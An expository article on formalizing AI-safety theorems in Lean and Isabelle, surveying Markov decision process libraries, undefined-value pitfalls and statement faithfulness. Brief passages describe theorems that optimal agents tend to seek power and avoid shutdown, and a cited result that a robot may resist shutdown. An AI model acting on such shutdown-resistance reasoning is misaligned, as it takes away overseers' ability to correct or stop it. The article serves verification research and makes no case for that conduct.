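# What Lean and Isabelle need before they can check theorems on power-seeking and corrigibility

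## What it takes to state a theorem about an agent in a proof assistant

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed axioms and rules. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants for pure mathematics and engineers use them to verify hardware and software, but theorems about artificial agents are a less familiar application. Over roughly the past decade, AI safety researchers have published theorems on when an agent that pursues its goal optimally tends to gain power, when it lets a human switch it off, and how to change its goal so that it is indifferent to being switched off. They wrote these theorems as ordinary mathematics for human readers. Before a proof assistant can check one, someone has to formally define every term in its statement, including "agent" and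 "goal".

### The checker and the library

Users need to trust only a small part of a proof assistant. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user's proof script produces an explicit proof object, which a small program called the kernel verifies. The software around the kernel can contain bugs without harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs whatever their source. Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, uses higher-order logic, while Lean uses dependent type theory. Isabelle/HOL also guards against invalid proofs differently, by letting only a small core of its code create theorems. The choice of logic affects how definitions are written much more than which definitions a theorem needs.

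Almost everyone who states a theorem in a proof assistant builds on a library, a collection of definitions and proved theorems that later work can import. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which a large community maintains. Isabelle users publish their developments in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), which is refereed. A library definition usually comes with dozens of lemmas about it. If the library lacks a concept, the newcomer has to write both the definition and the lemmas. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind hosts, includes 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its statements need and Mathlib does not yet have.

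### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, give a simple example of what a proof checker cannot do. Suppose a file defines an operation named "mul" and proves that mul x y = mul y x for all integers x and y. If "mul" is not defined as integer multiplication, the proof is still correct, but it does not show that integer multiplication is commutative. The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the last of which runs several independently written kernels on the same proof in case one of them has a bug. Even for that last check, it lists human error in the theorem's statement as a remaining risk.

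Such errors are easy to miss. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a theorem from first-year analysis, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only the first is right. The second omits the hypothesis that the set is non-empty, which makes it false, since a function on the empty set has no maximum. The third swaps two quantifiers and becomes "for every point y there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y. Anyone who tried to prove the second version would get stuck and find the mistake, but the third has a one-line proof, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

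When AI systems write formal statements, many can compile without being faithful to the original. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical English into Lean. A tool-using AI agent produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were judged faithful. People make these mistakes too. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that failed to capture the intended mathematics. In 140 of them the writer had misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and in another 103 the writer had overlooked how Lean represents some type or operation. One of these 103 defined a polynomial with all odd coefficients by requiring coefficient number i to be odd for every natural number i. No polynomial satisfied the definition, because in Lean, as in ordinary algebra, the coefficients beyond a polynomial's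 degree are all 0, which is even.

There are two main defences, and neither is a guarantee. One is to have someone who knows both Lean and the subject read the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* treats this as a necessary part of verifying any theorem whose statement is not already in Mathlib. The other is to test definitions as programmers test code, by proving small facts that should hold. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such test statements. Its maintainers also run AlphaProof, DeepMind's automated prover, on the whole collection. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find badly written statements.

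A good statement is useful long before anyone can prove it. When OpenAI announced its proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Lean version proved the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to details such as imports and notation. People had written and reviewed that statement in advance. The theorems on power and shutdown could also be stated first and proved later, by a person or an automated system.

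### Values for undefined expressions

Almost every definition about agents is open to errors from placeholder values, the arbitrary values that a proof assistant gives to expressions mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean and Isabelle/HOL, every function returns a value for every input of the right type, so 1/0 must have a value, which by convention is 0. Paulson (2021), who created Isabelle, defends this convention in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, pointing out that many laws of division then hold without conditions. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z is true for every z, including 0. Other laws keep their conditions, and x/x = 1 still requires that x is not 0. The convention leads to no contradiction, because the formal operation is a function that agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined.

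A system can instead require, for every division, a proof that the divisor is not zero, or it can use a logic that tracks which expressions are defined. Both make everyday work more laborious, and most users prefer the placeholder.

The supremum is a riskier case. The supremum of a set of real numbers is its least upper bound, and it exists only if the set is non-empty and bounded above. Mathlib assigns 0 in all other cases, so the set {1, 2, 3, …} has supremum 0 in Lean, which is smaller than every member. Suppose someone defines the best result an agent can achieve as the supremum of the results of all its possible strategies. If those results have no upper bound, the agent's best result is 0, and a theorem that compares two such agents may be true only because 0 ≥ 0. The remedy is to add the missing hypothesis, here boundedness, or to prove it from the other hypotheses. Papers often put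 such conditions in a footnote or leave readers to infer them.

### An agent with two states

The power theorems describe an agent and its surroundings by a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state, which depend on nothing earlier. Usually it also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. The agent multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

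One example is a machine that is either On or Off and has two actions, "run" and "stop". "Stop" turns the machine Off only half the time, and nothing turns it back On. The machine receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends On and 2 for each step it spends Off, counting from its initial state. The discount factor γ is ½.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
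| On | run | On | 1 |
| On | stop | On or Off, probability ½ each | 1 |
| Off | run or stop | Off | 2 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. This machine has four such policies, but only the choice at On matters. A policy's value function gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each starting state. From Off, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. From On, a policy that always runs earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A policy that always presses stop has some value v at On. The machine collects 1 now, and at the next step it is equally likely to be still On, where the value is v, or Off, where the value is 4. Solving v = 1 + ½(½v + ½ · 4) gives v = 8/3, so pressing stop is better than running.

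That little equation for v is an instance of the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The version for the best achievable value V includes a choice of action:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of [ sum over next states s′ of T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a. For γ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, exactly one function V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. In the example, V(Off) = 4 and V(On) = 8/3. At On, running for one step and pressing stop thereafter would bring 1 + ½ · 8/3 = 7/3, which is less than 8/3, so "stop" attains the maximum. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. The machine has two optimal policies because its choice of action when Off makes no difference, so a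 formal statement that mentioned "the" optimal policy would need correcting.

Formalizing even this small model requires decisions that a human reader barely notices. Papers differ on what an MDP contains. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) includes the reward function, the discount rate and an initial state in the definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) leaves out all three because its theorems compare many reward functions in one environment and let the discount rate vary. It attaches rewards to states, as in the example, while *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) attaches them to state-action pairs.

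Definitions of a policy also vary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy in full generality as a function from the entire history so far to probabilities for the next action. Under this definition, the machine has infinitely many policies instead of four. The extra policies don't raise the optimal value for discounted reward in a finite MDP, and textbooks switch between the two definitions without comment. In a proof assistant, someone has to prove that the two optimal values are equal, because one is defined as a maximum over four numbers and the other as a supremum over an infinite set. Someone also has to prove that the set is bounded, since otherwise the supremum could be the placeholder value.

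The ends of the range of γ cause the most trouble. At γ = 0 only the present reward counts, so the machine's value at On is 1 whatever it does, and all four policies are optimal by the ordinary definition. Turner and colleagues instead define the set of optimal policies at γ = 0 as the limit of the sets for small positive γ. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the only optimal choice at On is "stop", so their definition yields two optimal policies at γ = 0. The always-run policy has value 1/(1 − γ) at On for every γ below 1. At γ = 1 the sum of rewards is infinite, but a proof assistant evaluates the formula as 1/0, which is 0. A formalizer who copied the formula and let γ range over all numbers from 0 to 1 would therefore prove theorems that assign a value of 0 to a machine that earns 1 at every step forever.

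Anyone who writes formal definitions of policy and value can partly test them on this example by proving that the machine's optimal values are 8/3 and 4.

### Three groups of theorems

The first group concerns optimal policies and power. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state, roughly, by how well an optimal agent can do from there on average over many reward functions. They prove that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid shutdown. The exact definition of "most" involves rearranging which states get which rewards. In the example, exchanging the two rewards so that On earns 2 and Off earns 1 changes the optimal choice at On from "stop" to "run".

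The second group concerns the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide, and the theorems give conditions under which waiting is its best move. In later versions, the players may have private information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals.

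The third group covers utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to the agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. If the agent expects a utility of 10 when left alone and 4 when shut down, the term adds 6 if it is shut down.

Discussions of the last two groups often use the word corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), following Soares and colleagues (2015), calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. "Tolerates" and "assists" have no mathematical meaning until an author defines them. In the off-switch game, the formal counterpart is an inequality between expected payoffs. A proof assistant can check that the inequality follows from the assumptions, but the reader has to judge whether it deserves to be called corrigibility.

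### Two lists and three marks

To find out how much of what a theorem needs is already in a library, one can write two lists. The first contains every notion in the theorem's statement and everything those notions depend on. The second contains what only the proof needs. One can then mark each item as present in the library, present in an unsuitable form, or absent.

The lists are separate because mistakes in them have different consequences. If someone misdefines a notion in the statement, the theorem means something else, and the kernel still accepts it. A mistake in a notion that only the proof uses can waste weeks of work, but it cannot produce a false theorem. For example, stating that every finite MDP with γ below 1 has an optimal policy requires probabilities, policies and expected discounted reward. The Bellman equation is central to the subject but does not appear in the statement,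 so it belongs on the second list.

The lists are not always clearly separate, because a definition can depend on a theorem. Defining the expected total reward over an endless run normally requires a probability measure on infinite sequences of states, and Zhang notes that constructing one takes a substantial result, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. For finite MDPs, one can instead compute the expected reward at each step from powers of a matrix of transition probabilities and add up the discounted results, so the statement doesn't need to mention infinite sequences of states.

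"Present in an unsuitable form" is the mark that takes the most judgement. Sometimes a familiar name refers to a different notion. Zhang warns that Mathlib's IsMarkovKernel property means only that the probabilities out of each state form a proper distribution, and has nothing to do with whether the future depends on the past. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* met a subtler case in a question about splitting a group into cosets, which are shifted copies of its subgroups. Mathlib's general notion of partition, when applied to subgroups, combined the parts into the subgroup they generate, which can be larger than their union, so the contributors had to write a new definition.

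Other mismatches are easy to fix in one direction and hard in the other. A library that defines rewards on state-action pairs can express a theorem with rewards on states by giving every action in a state the same reward. The reverse requires enlarging the set of states so that each one also records the action, and a theorem that counts rearrangements of states would then count rearrangements of this larger set.

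## What Isabelle already has on Markov decision processes

Isabelle users can import most of what a theorem about discounted reward needs: states, actions, policies, expected reward, and a proof that optimal policies exist. The definitions come in three versions. *Markov Models* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025) covers Markov chains and MDPs, with applications to network protocols and programs. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) adds rewards and discounting to that work. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) is a separate version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

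In the table, 's stands for any type of states, 'a stands for any type of actions, and ⇒ forms a function type. The type 's pmf contains the probability distributions over 's that assign all their probability to countably many states.

| | Hölzl and Nipkow | Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | Chevallier and Fleuriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | K :: 's ⇒ 's pmf set | K :: 's × 'a ⇒ 's pmf | K :: 's ⇒ 's pmf set |
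| Available actions | the members of K s, at least one | A :: 's ⇒ 'a set, never empty | the members of K s, at least one and finitely many |
| Rewards in an MDP | none | r :: 's × 'a ⇒ real, bounded | R :: 's × 's × 's pmf ⇒ real |
| Policies | may depend on history | may depend on history and chance | one fixed action per state |
| Discount rate | none | 0 ≤ l < 1 | 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1, with γ < 1 for the optimality theorem |

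### Transition systems and infinite traces

In a Markov chain, each state has one distribution over next states, so the chain is a function of type 's ⇒ 's pmf. In Hölzl and Nipkow's MDPs, each state s has a set K s of such distributions, and choosing an action means choosing one of them. For the On/Off machine of the previous section, K On has two members, "stay On" and "On or Off with probability ½ each". K Off has only one, because actions have no names and "run" and "stop" both leave the machine Off. The machine's four simple policies therefore become two. This doesn't affect a theorem about how often an agent visits each state, but it would change the meaning of a theorem that counts actions.

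Many questions about an MDP concern infinite sequences of states, called traces. Hölzl, in *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL*, constructs a probability measure on traces for each starting state of a chain and proves an iteration rule for it:

E from s of f(ω) = sum over next states t of K(s)(t) · ( E from t of f(t·ω) )

Here ω is the trace after the starting state, and t·ω is ω with t put in front. The rule reduces a statement about infinite runs to one step plus the same statement about runs from the next state.

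For MDPs, Hölzl replaces policies with configurations. A configuration consists of the current state, the chosen distribution, and another configuration for each possible next state. This amounts to a policy with memory, since the choice can depend on every state visited so far. However, the chosen distribution must be in K s, so the agent cannot randomize between two actions unless K s contains the mixture.

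The maximal expectation, E-sup s f, is the supremum of the expected value of f over all valid configurations that start in s, and E-inf s f is the infimum. Both take values in the non-negative reals extended by ∞, so an unbounded set of values has supremum ∞ and the placeholder problem does not arise. But f cannot be negative, so anyone who uses E-sup for discounted reward must first add a constant to make all the rewards non-negative.

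For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Hölzl proves that some memoryless policy attains the maximal probability of reaching a target set. The proof characterizes that probability by an equation much like Bellman's. Such equations can have more than one solution, as the example shows. Let p be the probability that the machine, starting from On, ever reaches Off. The equation for the maximum is p = max(p, ½p + ½), and p = 1 is the only probability that solves it. For the minimum, the equation is p = min(p, ½p + ½), which every p from 0 to 1 solves. The true minimum is 0, because the machine can run forever. Hölzl's theorem therefore uses the least solution.

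*Markov Models* attaches rewards only to single chains, but its theory of single chains contains something the power theorems need. For states s and t and a number z, it defines

gf-G s t z = p₀ + p₁z + p₂z² + …

where pₙ is the probability of being in t after n steps from s. With the discount rate for z, this is the discounted expected number of visits to t. Turner and colleagues' visit distribution function collects these numbers for all t under a fixed policy. A memoryless policy turns an MDP into a chain, and Hölzl and Nipkow prove that the two trace measures then agree, so a formalizer can apply gf-G to the chain directly. For the policy that always presses stop, starting from On with γ = ½, the discounted visits to On are 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and those to Off are 2/3. Multiplying by the rewards 1 and 2 gives 4/3 + 4/3 = 8/3, the value found earlier from the Bellman equation.

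### MDPs with rewards

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that they could not use Hölzl's MDPs because their analysis needs policies that choose actions at random. They gave actions their own type and wrote the transition function as K :: 's × 'a ⇒ 's pmf. A separate function A lists the actions available in each state.

The definitions are in locales, which are named contexts with fixed objects and assumptions. Isabelle turns each theorem proved inside a locale into a general theorem with those assumptions as hypotheses. The first locale, discrete-MDP, requires countable types of states and actions and at least one available action in every state. The second, MDP-reward, adds a bounded reward function r and a discount rate l ≥ 0. The third, MDP-reward-disc, adds the assumption that l < 1.

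A policy has type ('s × 'a) list ⇒ 's ⇒ 'a pmf. It takes the list of past state-action pairs and the present state, and returns a distribution over actions. The entry also defines narrower classes of policies. Markovian policies depend only on the time and the present state, stationary policies use the same rule at every step, and deterministic policies involve no randomness.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define the value of a policy as the limit, as n grows, of its expected discounted reward over the first n steps, where the expectation is over infinite sequences of states and actions. Other formalizers had avoided infinite sequences by adding up the expected reward at each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that both definitions give the same number, so a formalizer can state a theorem using the textbook definition and then prove it using the step-by-step sum, which is more convenient.

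The entry defines the value in MDP-reward but doesn't assume l < 1 until MDP-reward-disc. At l = 1, the machine that always runs has partial sums 1, 2, 3, …, which have no limit. Isabelle's limit operator then returns an unspecified number. A theorem stated in MDP-reward could turn out to be about that number, so statements about infinite discounted reward belong in MDP-reward-disc.

The entry defines the optimal value V*(s) as the supremum of the values at s of all policies, including those that depend on history or choose actions at random. It proves that these values are bounded, so the supremum exists. The main theorem, stated here with γ in place of the entry's l, has two parts.

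- V* is the only bounded function v that satisfies, for every state s, v(s) = sup over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of K(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) ].
- If A(s) is finite for every s, there is a function d that assigns each state one available action and whose value equals V* in every state at once.

The second part is lemma thm-6-2-10 in the entry, which follows Puterman's textbook on MDPs. It shows that an agent that always applies d does as well as any agent that remembers the past or randomizes. Without the finiteness condition, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if a state offers actions 1, 2, 3, … and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step from then on, the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ), but no policy attains it. For such cases, the entry proves that for every ε > 0, some stationary deterministic policy comes within ε of V* in all states.

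### The proof through the Bellman operator

The Bellman operator 𝓛 takes a guess v at the value function and returns the right-hand side of the equation above. Its fixed points, the functions v with 𝓛v = v, are the solutions of that equation.

Suppose two guesses differ by at most c in every state. After one application of 𝓛 they differ by at most γc, because neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can increase the greatest difference. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that in a complete space, a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. To apply the theorem, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to create a type of bounded functions, because Isabelle's library only had a type of bounded continuous functions.

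If we start with 0 in both states of the machine with γ = ½, applying 𝓛 repeatedly gives the pairs (1, 2), (1.75, 3) and (2.1875, 3.5) for (On, Off), which converge to (8/3, 4). The larger of the two errors is 4 at the start, then 2, 1 and ½. The reachability equation had many solutions because it had no discount to make the errors shrink this way.

It remains to show that the fixed point is V*. If 𝓛v ≤ v, then no policy can do better than v, because acting for n steps and then collecting v yields at most v, and the effect of everything after step n shrinks like γⁿ. If v ≤ 𝓛v, then for any ε > 0 some rule for choosing actions satisfies the one-step inequality up to ε, and applying that rule forever yields at least v − ε/(1 − γ). A fixed point satisfies both inequalities, so it equals V*.

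The first inequality covers only Markovian policies, but the theorem is about all policies, so the entry constructs a Markovian substitute for any given policy and starting state. At step n in state x, the substitute takes each action with the probability that the original takes it, given that the process is in x at step n. Both policies then have the same distribution of state-action pairs at every step, and so the same expected reward. If the process cannot be in x at step n, this conditional probability is undefined, and the definition uses an arbitrary available action. The choice is harmless because the case never arises during a run.

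When every A(s) is finite, let d pick an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for V*. V* is then also a fixed point of the operator that applies d at each step. That operator also shrinks distances, and its only fixed point is the value of d, so d has value V*.

The power theorems concern the set of all optimal policies, and whether some policy in that set takes a given action. The entry has a predicate for the optimal actions in a state, so the full set can be defined briefly. For the machine, the predicate holds for "stop" at On and for both actions at Off. At γ = 0 the set follows the ordinary definition of optimality, so Turner and colleagues' limit version would need a separate definition.

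### Verified algorithms

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also verified programs for five algorithms that compute optimal or nearly optimal policies, in a development of about 13,000 lines. Value iteration applies 𝓛 repeatedly, as in the example. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of a policy and improving it. Modified policy iteration evaluates each policy only approximately, and Gauss-Seidel value iteration uses each new value as soon as it is available. Backward induction is for problems with a last step.

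Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's work exposed gaps in Puterman's textbook. His treatment of the Gauss-Seidel method tacitly assumes that some decision rule attains a certain supremum, which they proved. They also had to change the method's last step to prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal. The stopping test they print has a smaller problem. It checks whether the distance between successive guesses is less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). At γ = 0 this bound is 0, because Isabelle defines division by zero as 0, and no distance is less than 0, so a literal transcription would never stop. Multiplying both sides by 2γ fixes this.

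On 47 planning problems, verified value iteration with exact fractions solved 24 within the time and memory limits. Floating-point arithmetic solved 41, but without the formal guarantee. Using a fast unverified program for every iteration except the last, and the verified program with exact fractions for the last, solved 40 and kept the guarantee. One can test a new definition by running small environments through the verified code and comparing the output with what the definition implies, though none of this is needed to state a theorem about power.

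In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) went on to verify an algorithm for MDPs with too many states to list one by one. Each state assigns a value to each of several variables. A ring of four computers, each working or broken, has 16 states, but each computer's next condition depends only on its own condition and its predecessor's, so four small tables replace a 16-by-16 one. The algorithm approximates the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions. If the weights stop changing and the resulting approximation v satisfies the Bellman equation to within e in every state, the theorem guarantees that v is within 2γe/(1 − γ) of V*.

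Schäffeler and Abdulaziz reused the existing definition of expected reward. They showed that their new systems satisfy the assumptions of the existing locale and so inherited its theorems, which also gives readers more reason to trust the new definitions. The compact representation would help little with the power theorems, because those involve permuting whole states, and most permutations of the 16 states do not preserve the division into four computers.

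### The 2021 formalization

Chevallier and Fleuriot kept Hölzl's idea that an action is a distribution over next states, but let the reward depend on the state, the next state and the action. They consider only policies that fix one action per state, so they prove only that one such policy is the best of these. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that such a policy is best among all policies.

They first tried to build on Hölzl's finite MDPs, where the states form a finite set inside a possibly larger type. Every function then needed values on "invalid" states outside the set, and every theorem needed a hypothesis to exclude them, so they switched to a type that is itself finite. This suits the power theorems, because a permutation of the states is then a bijection from the type to itself. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* also has a locale for finite types, so a formalizer can use a finite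 type and still have the stronger theorem.

Their locale allows γ = 1. The value still converges in that case if the agent is certain to reach, within a bounded time, a state that it cannot leave and that gives zero reward. The example's Off state does not meet this condition because it gives a reward of 2 at every step.

### Average reward, partial observation and games

Neither *Markov Models* nor *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* treats any of these subjects as such. Other entries in the Archive may fill some of the gaps, so anyone who needs one of these notions should search there before defining it. How much is missing varies by subject.

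Average reward is easy to define with what exists. The expected reward over n steps makes sense at l = 1, so one can divide it by n and let n grow. In the long run, the machine earns 1 per step if it always runs and 2 if it always presses stop. The entry lacks an optimality equation for the average and a proof that an optimal policy exists. *Markov Models* has part of the groundwork for single chains, including stationary distributions and a proof that a chain settles into one under suitable conditions. These conditions exclude periodic chains. For example, a chain that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, but the probability of finding it in the first state keeps switching between 1 and 0.

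A policy is optimal for all discount rates near 1 if, for some γ₀ < 1, it is optimal for every γ between γ₀ and 1. The existing definitions are enough to state this. For the machine, always running is worth 1/(1 − γ) from On and always pressing stop is worth 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ/2)), which is larger for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A proof that every finite MDP has such a policy can start from the formula that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove for the value of a stationary policy, (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P is the policy's transition matrix. The entries of this vector are quotients of polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies in a given state are equal either at every discount rate or at only finitely many. Above the last of these rates, the ranking no longer changes. The entry contains the formula but not the rest of this proof.

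Schäffeler and Abdulaziz leave partial observation, where the agent sees a signal instead of the state, to future work. Their policies take the full history of states, but one could model partial observation by allowing only policies that act the same way whenever the signals have been the same. The value of each such policy is already defined. The main theorem would no longer apply, since the best of these policies may need memory.

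These entries are further from covering games. They have one policy and one reward function. E-sup and E-inf give the highest and lowest expected values that choices can produce, with all choices maximizing in the first case and all minimizing in the second. A game needs a strategy and a payoff for each player, and a definition of equilibrium.

### Probability measures on reward functions

The power theorems average over reward functions, so they need a probability distribution on real vectors with one coordinate per state. The type pmf cannot express a continuous distribution such as the uniform one, but Isabelle's more general type, 'a measure, can. As Hölzl describes it, an object M of this type consists of an underlying set, a collection of measurable subsets, and a function that gives each measurable subset its size. The predicate prob-space M is true when the whole set has size 1.

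If the states form a finite type 's, a reward function on states is a vector of type real^'s. A distribution over reward functions is then a measure D on that type that satisfies prob-space and whose measurable sets are the Borel sets (the smallest σ-algebra containing the open sets).

Isabelle writes the image of a measure M under a map f as distr M N f, where N specifies the measurable sets of the target. The image measure of a set B is the measure under M of the points that f sends into B. Hölzl uses this operation to turn a measure on sequences of configurations into one on sequences of states. For the power theorems, f would rearrange the coordinates of a reward vector. If D always yields reward 1 for On and 2 for Off, its image under swapping the two states always yields 2 for On and 1 for Off. The definition of distr works properly only for measurable f. Rearranging coordinates is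 a continuous map, and Isabelle's library already has the theorem that continuous functions are Borel measurable.

The average optimal value of a state is an integral over D, and it is easy to forget to assume that the optimal value is integrable. Isabelle defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so without this assumption a distribution with very heavy tails could make a state's average optimal value 0 only because of that convention. Someone also has to prove that the optimal value is a measurable function of the rewards, which the locale's theorems do not address because the locale fixes the reward function. The proof should be short for a finite MDP, because the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the reward vector, one for each stationary deterministic policy.

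## What Lean already has on Markov decision processes

Mathlib covers probability in more generality than a finite MDP requires, but it appears to have no definition of an MDP. At least three Lean projects wrote their own in 2025 and 2026, and their definitions differ from one another about as much as the Isabelle ones do. None of the three appears to include a version of the main Isabelle theorem, that a policy with one fixed action per state can do as well as any other policy.

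### Measures, kernels and infinite runs in Mathlib

Mathlib has two main ways to express that a measure is a probability distribution, and the Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* discusses which to use. One can take a measure μ and assume the property IsProbabilityMeasure μ, or take a member of the type ProbabilityMeasure Ω, which comes with a proof that its total measure is 1. The first is convenient for a theorem about a single distribution D over reward functions. The second suits statements that treat distributions as members of a set, such as a count of the versions of D produced by permuting the states. A third option, the type PMF, resembles Isabelle's pmf and gives the probability of each outcome. Its probabilities are non-negative reals extended by ∞, so a formalizer has to convert them to ordinary reals before multiplying by a reward that may be negative.

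Mathlib can represent an MDP's transition function as a Markov kernel from S × A to S. Mathlib's *Markov Kernels* defines a kernel from α to β as a measurable map from α to the measures on β. The kernel is Markov if each of those measures is a probability measure. When S and A are finite and every subset is measurable, the map is automatically measurable. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) explains how the library also uses kernels to build conditional distributions, posterior distributions and independence.

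The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which turns step-by-step probabilities into one measure on infinite sequences, entered Mathlib in March 2025. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the proof. In Mathlib's version, documented in *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem*, the distribution of the next item can depend on the whole sequence so far, so the theorem covers policies with memory. For an MDP, each item is a state together with the action taken there. To get the next item, we draw a state from the transition probabilities and then an action from the policy. For the On/Off machine with the policy that always presses stop, the item (On, stop) leads to (On, stop) or (Off, stop) with probability ½ each. The function trajMeasure takes a distribution for the first item and the rules for all later steps, and returns the measure on infinite sequences. A policy's value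 is then the integral of the discounted sum of rewards.

Mathlib therefore has all the parts of the textbook definition of value, but someone still has to combine them. Atlas, a separate Lean project, has done this for Markov chains. It turns a kernel on single states into a kernel on histories that depends only on the last state, then applies Mathlib's theorem.

The discounted sum in Lean can also take a placeholder value, because Mathlib assigns 0 to any infinite series that does not converge. At γ = 1, the rewards of the machine that always runs form the series 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which Lean sets to 0. The formula 1/(1 − γ) gives the same placeholder, so a test comparing the series with the formula would pass there even though the series diverges.

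### One-off decisions and permutations

The closest thing in Mathlib to a theory of decisions is the set of statistical definitions in *Risk of an estimator*. There, an unknown parameter generates data, an estimator maps the data to an estimate, and a loss function assigns a loss to each estimate for each parameter. The average risk is the expected loss when the parameter has a given prior distribution. The Bayes risk is the infimum of the average risk over all estimators.

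An "estimate" can be any choice, including an action. Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth 10 with probability ¾ and −10 with probability ¼, while doing nothing is worth 0. Losses cannot be negative, so let the loss be 10 minus the payoff, a conversion that works whenever payoffs have an upper bound. The action then has an average loss of ¾ · 0 + ¼ · 20 = 5, and doing nothing has a loss of 10. The Bayes risk is therefore 5, and the best expected payoff is 10 − 5 = 5. Because losses take values from 0 to ∞, every infimum exists, and Mathlib proves that the Bayes risk is ∞ when there are data but no estimates to choose from. The corresponding supremum of real payoffs would be the placeholder 0.

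These definitions cover a single decision, such as the simplest off-switch game, but not a sequence of decisions with changing states. Mathlib's *Bayes estimator* also notes that Mathlib lacks measurable selection theorems, which give conditions for choosing a best option for each observation so that the choice is a measurable function of the observation. Proofs that optimal policies exist in MDPs with a continuum of states often depend on such theorems, though proofs for finite MDPs do not.

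Mathlib has the algebra for permuting states. Equiv.Perm S is the group of bijections from S to itself, and Mathlib has a proof that this group has n! elements when S has n. MulAction.orbit defines orbits for any group action, and Measure.map pushes a distribution forward along a permutation. Someone still has to define how a permutation acts on reward functions and on distributions over them.

Markov chains were much less developed in Lean in April 2025, when de Medeiros (2025) asked other users about them in *Stationary distribution of Markov chains*. One contributor thought Mathlib did not even define the Markov property. Degenne replied that Mathlib defined invariant measures of a kernel, which generalize stationary distributions, but had no theorems about them.

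### Three definitions outside Mathlib

Three projects define MDPs using Mathlib. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* documents MDPLib, a library for MDPs small enough to write out as tables. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* provides the code behind the formalization of reinforcement learning discussed earlier. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a neural network library with several kinds of MDP, the most general of which uses Mathlib's kernels.

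| | MDPLib | Zhang | TorchLean, with kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | finite | finite | any measurable space |
| Probabilities | in any ordered field | real | a Mathlib Markov kernel |
| Rewards depend on | state, action and next state | state and action | state and action |
| Discount rate | none | 0 ≤ γ < 1 | 0 ≤ γ < 1 |
| Policies | none listed | one distribution over actions per state | one action per state |
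| Main results | finite probability and measures of risk | convergence of two learning algorithms | properties of the Bellman operators |

### MDPLib

MDPLib's basic type is Findist, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one, over a finite sample space. An expectation is a finite sum, so proofs don't have to show that a function is measurable or integrable. The weights belong to a type W, which can be any ordered field. With rational numbers for W, Lean can calculate every definition, and with real numbers the same definitions give the standard theory. A second type, V, is for values that a theorem only compares and never averages. According to the UNH Team's *Formalization of Basic Dynamic Programming* (2026), the project's companion document, the code still used only rational numbers in March 2026. Support for real numbers, added later, makes MDPLib much more useful for the power theorems,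 whose rewards and discount rates are real.

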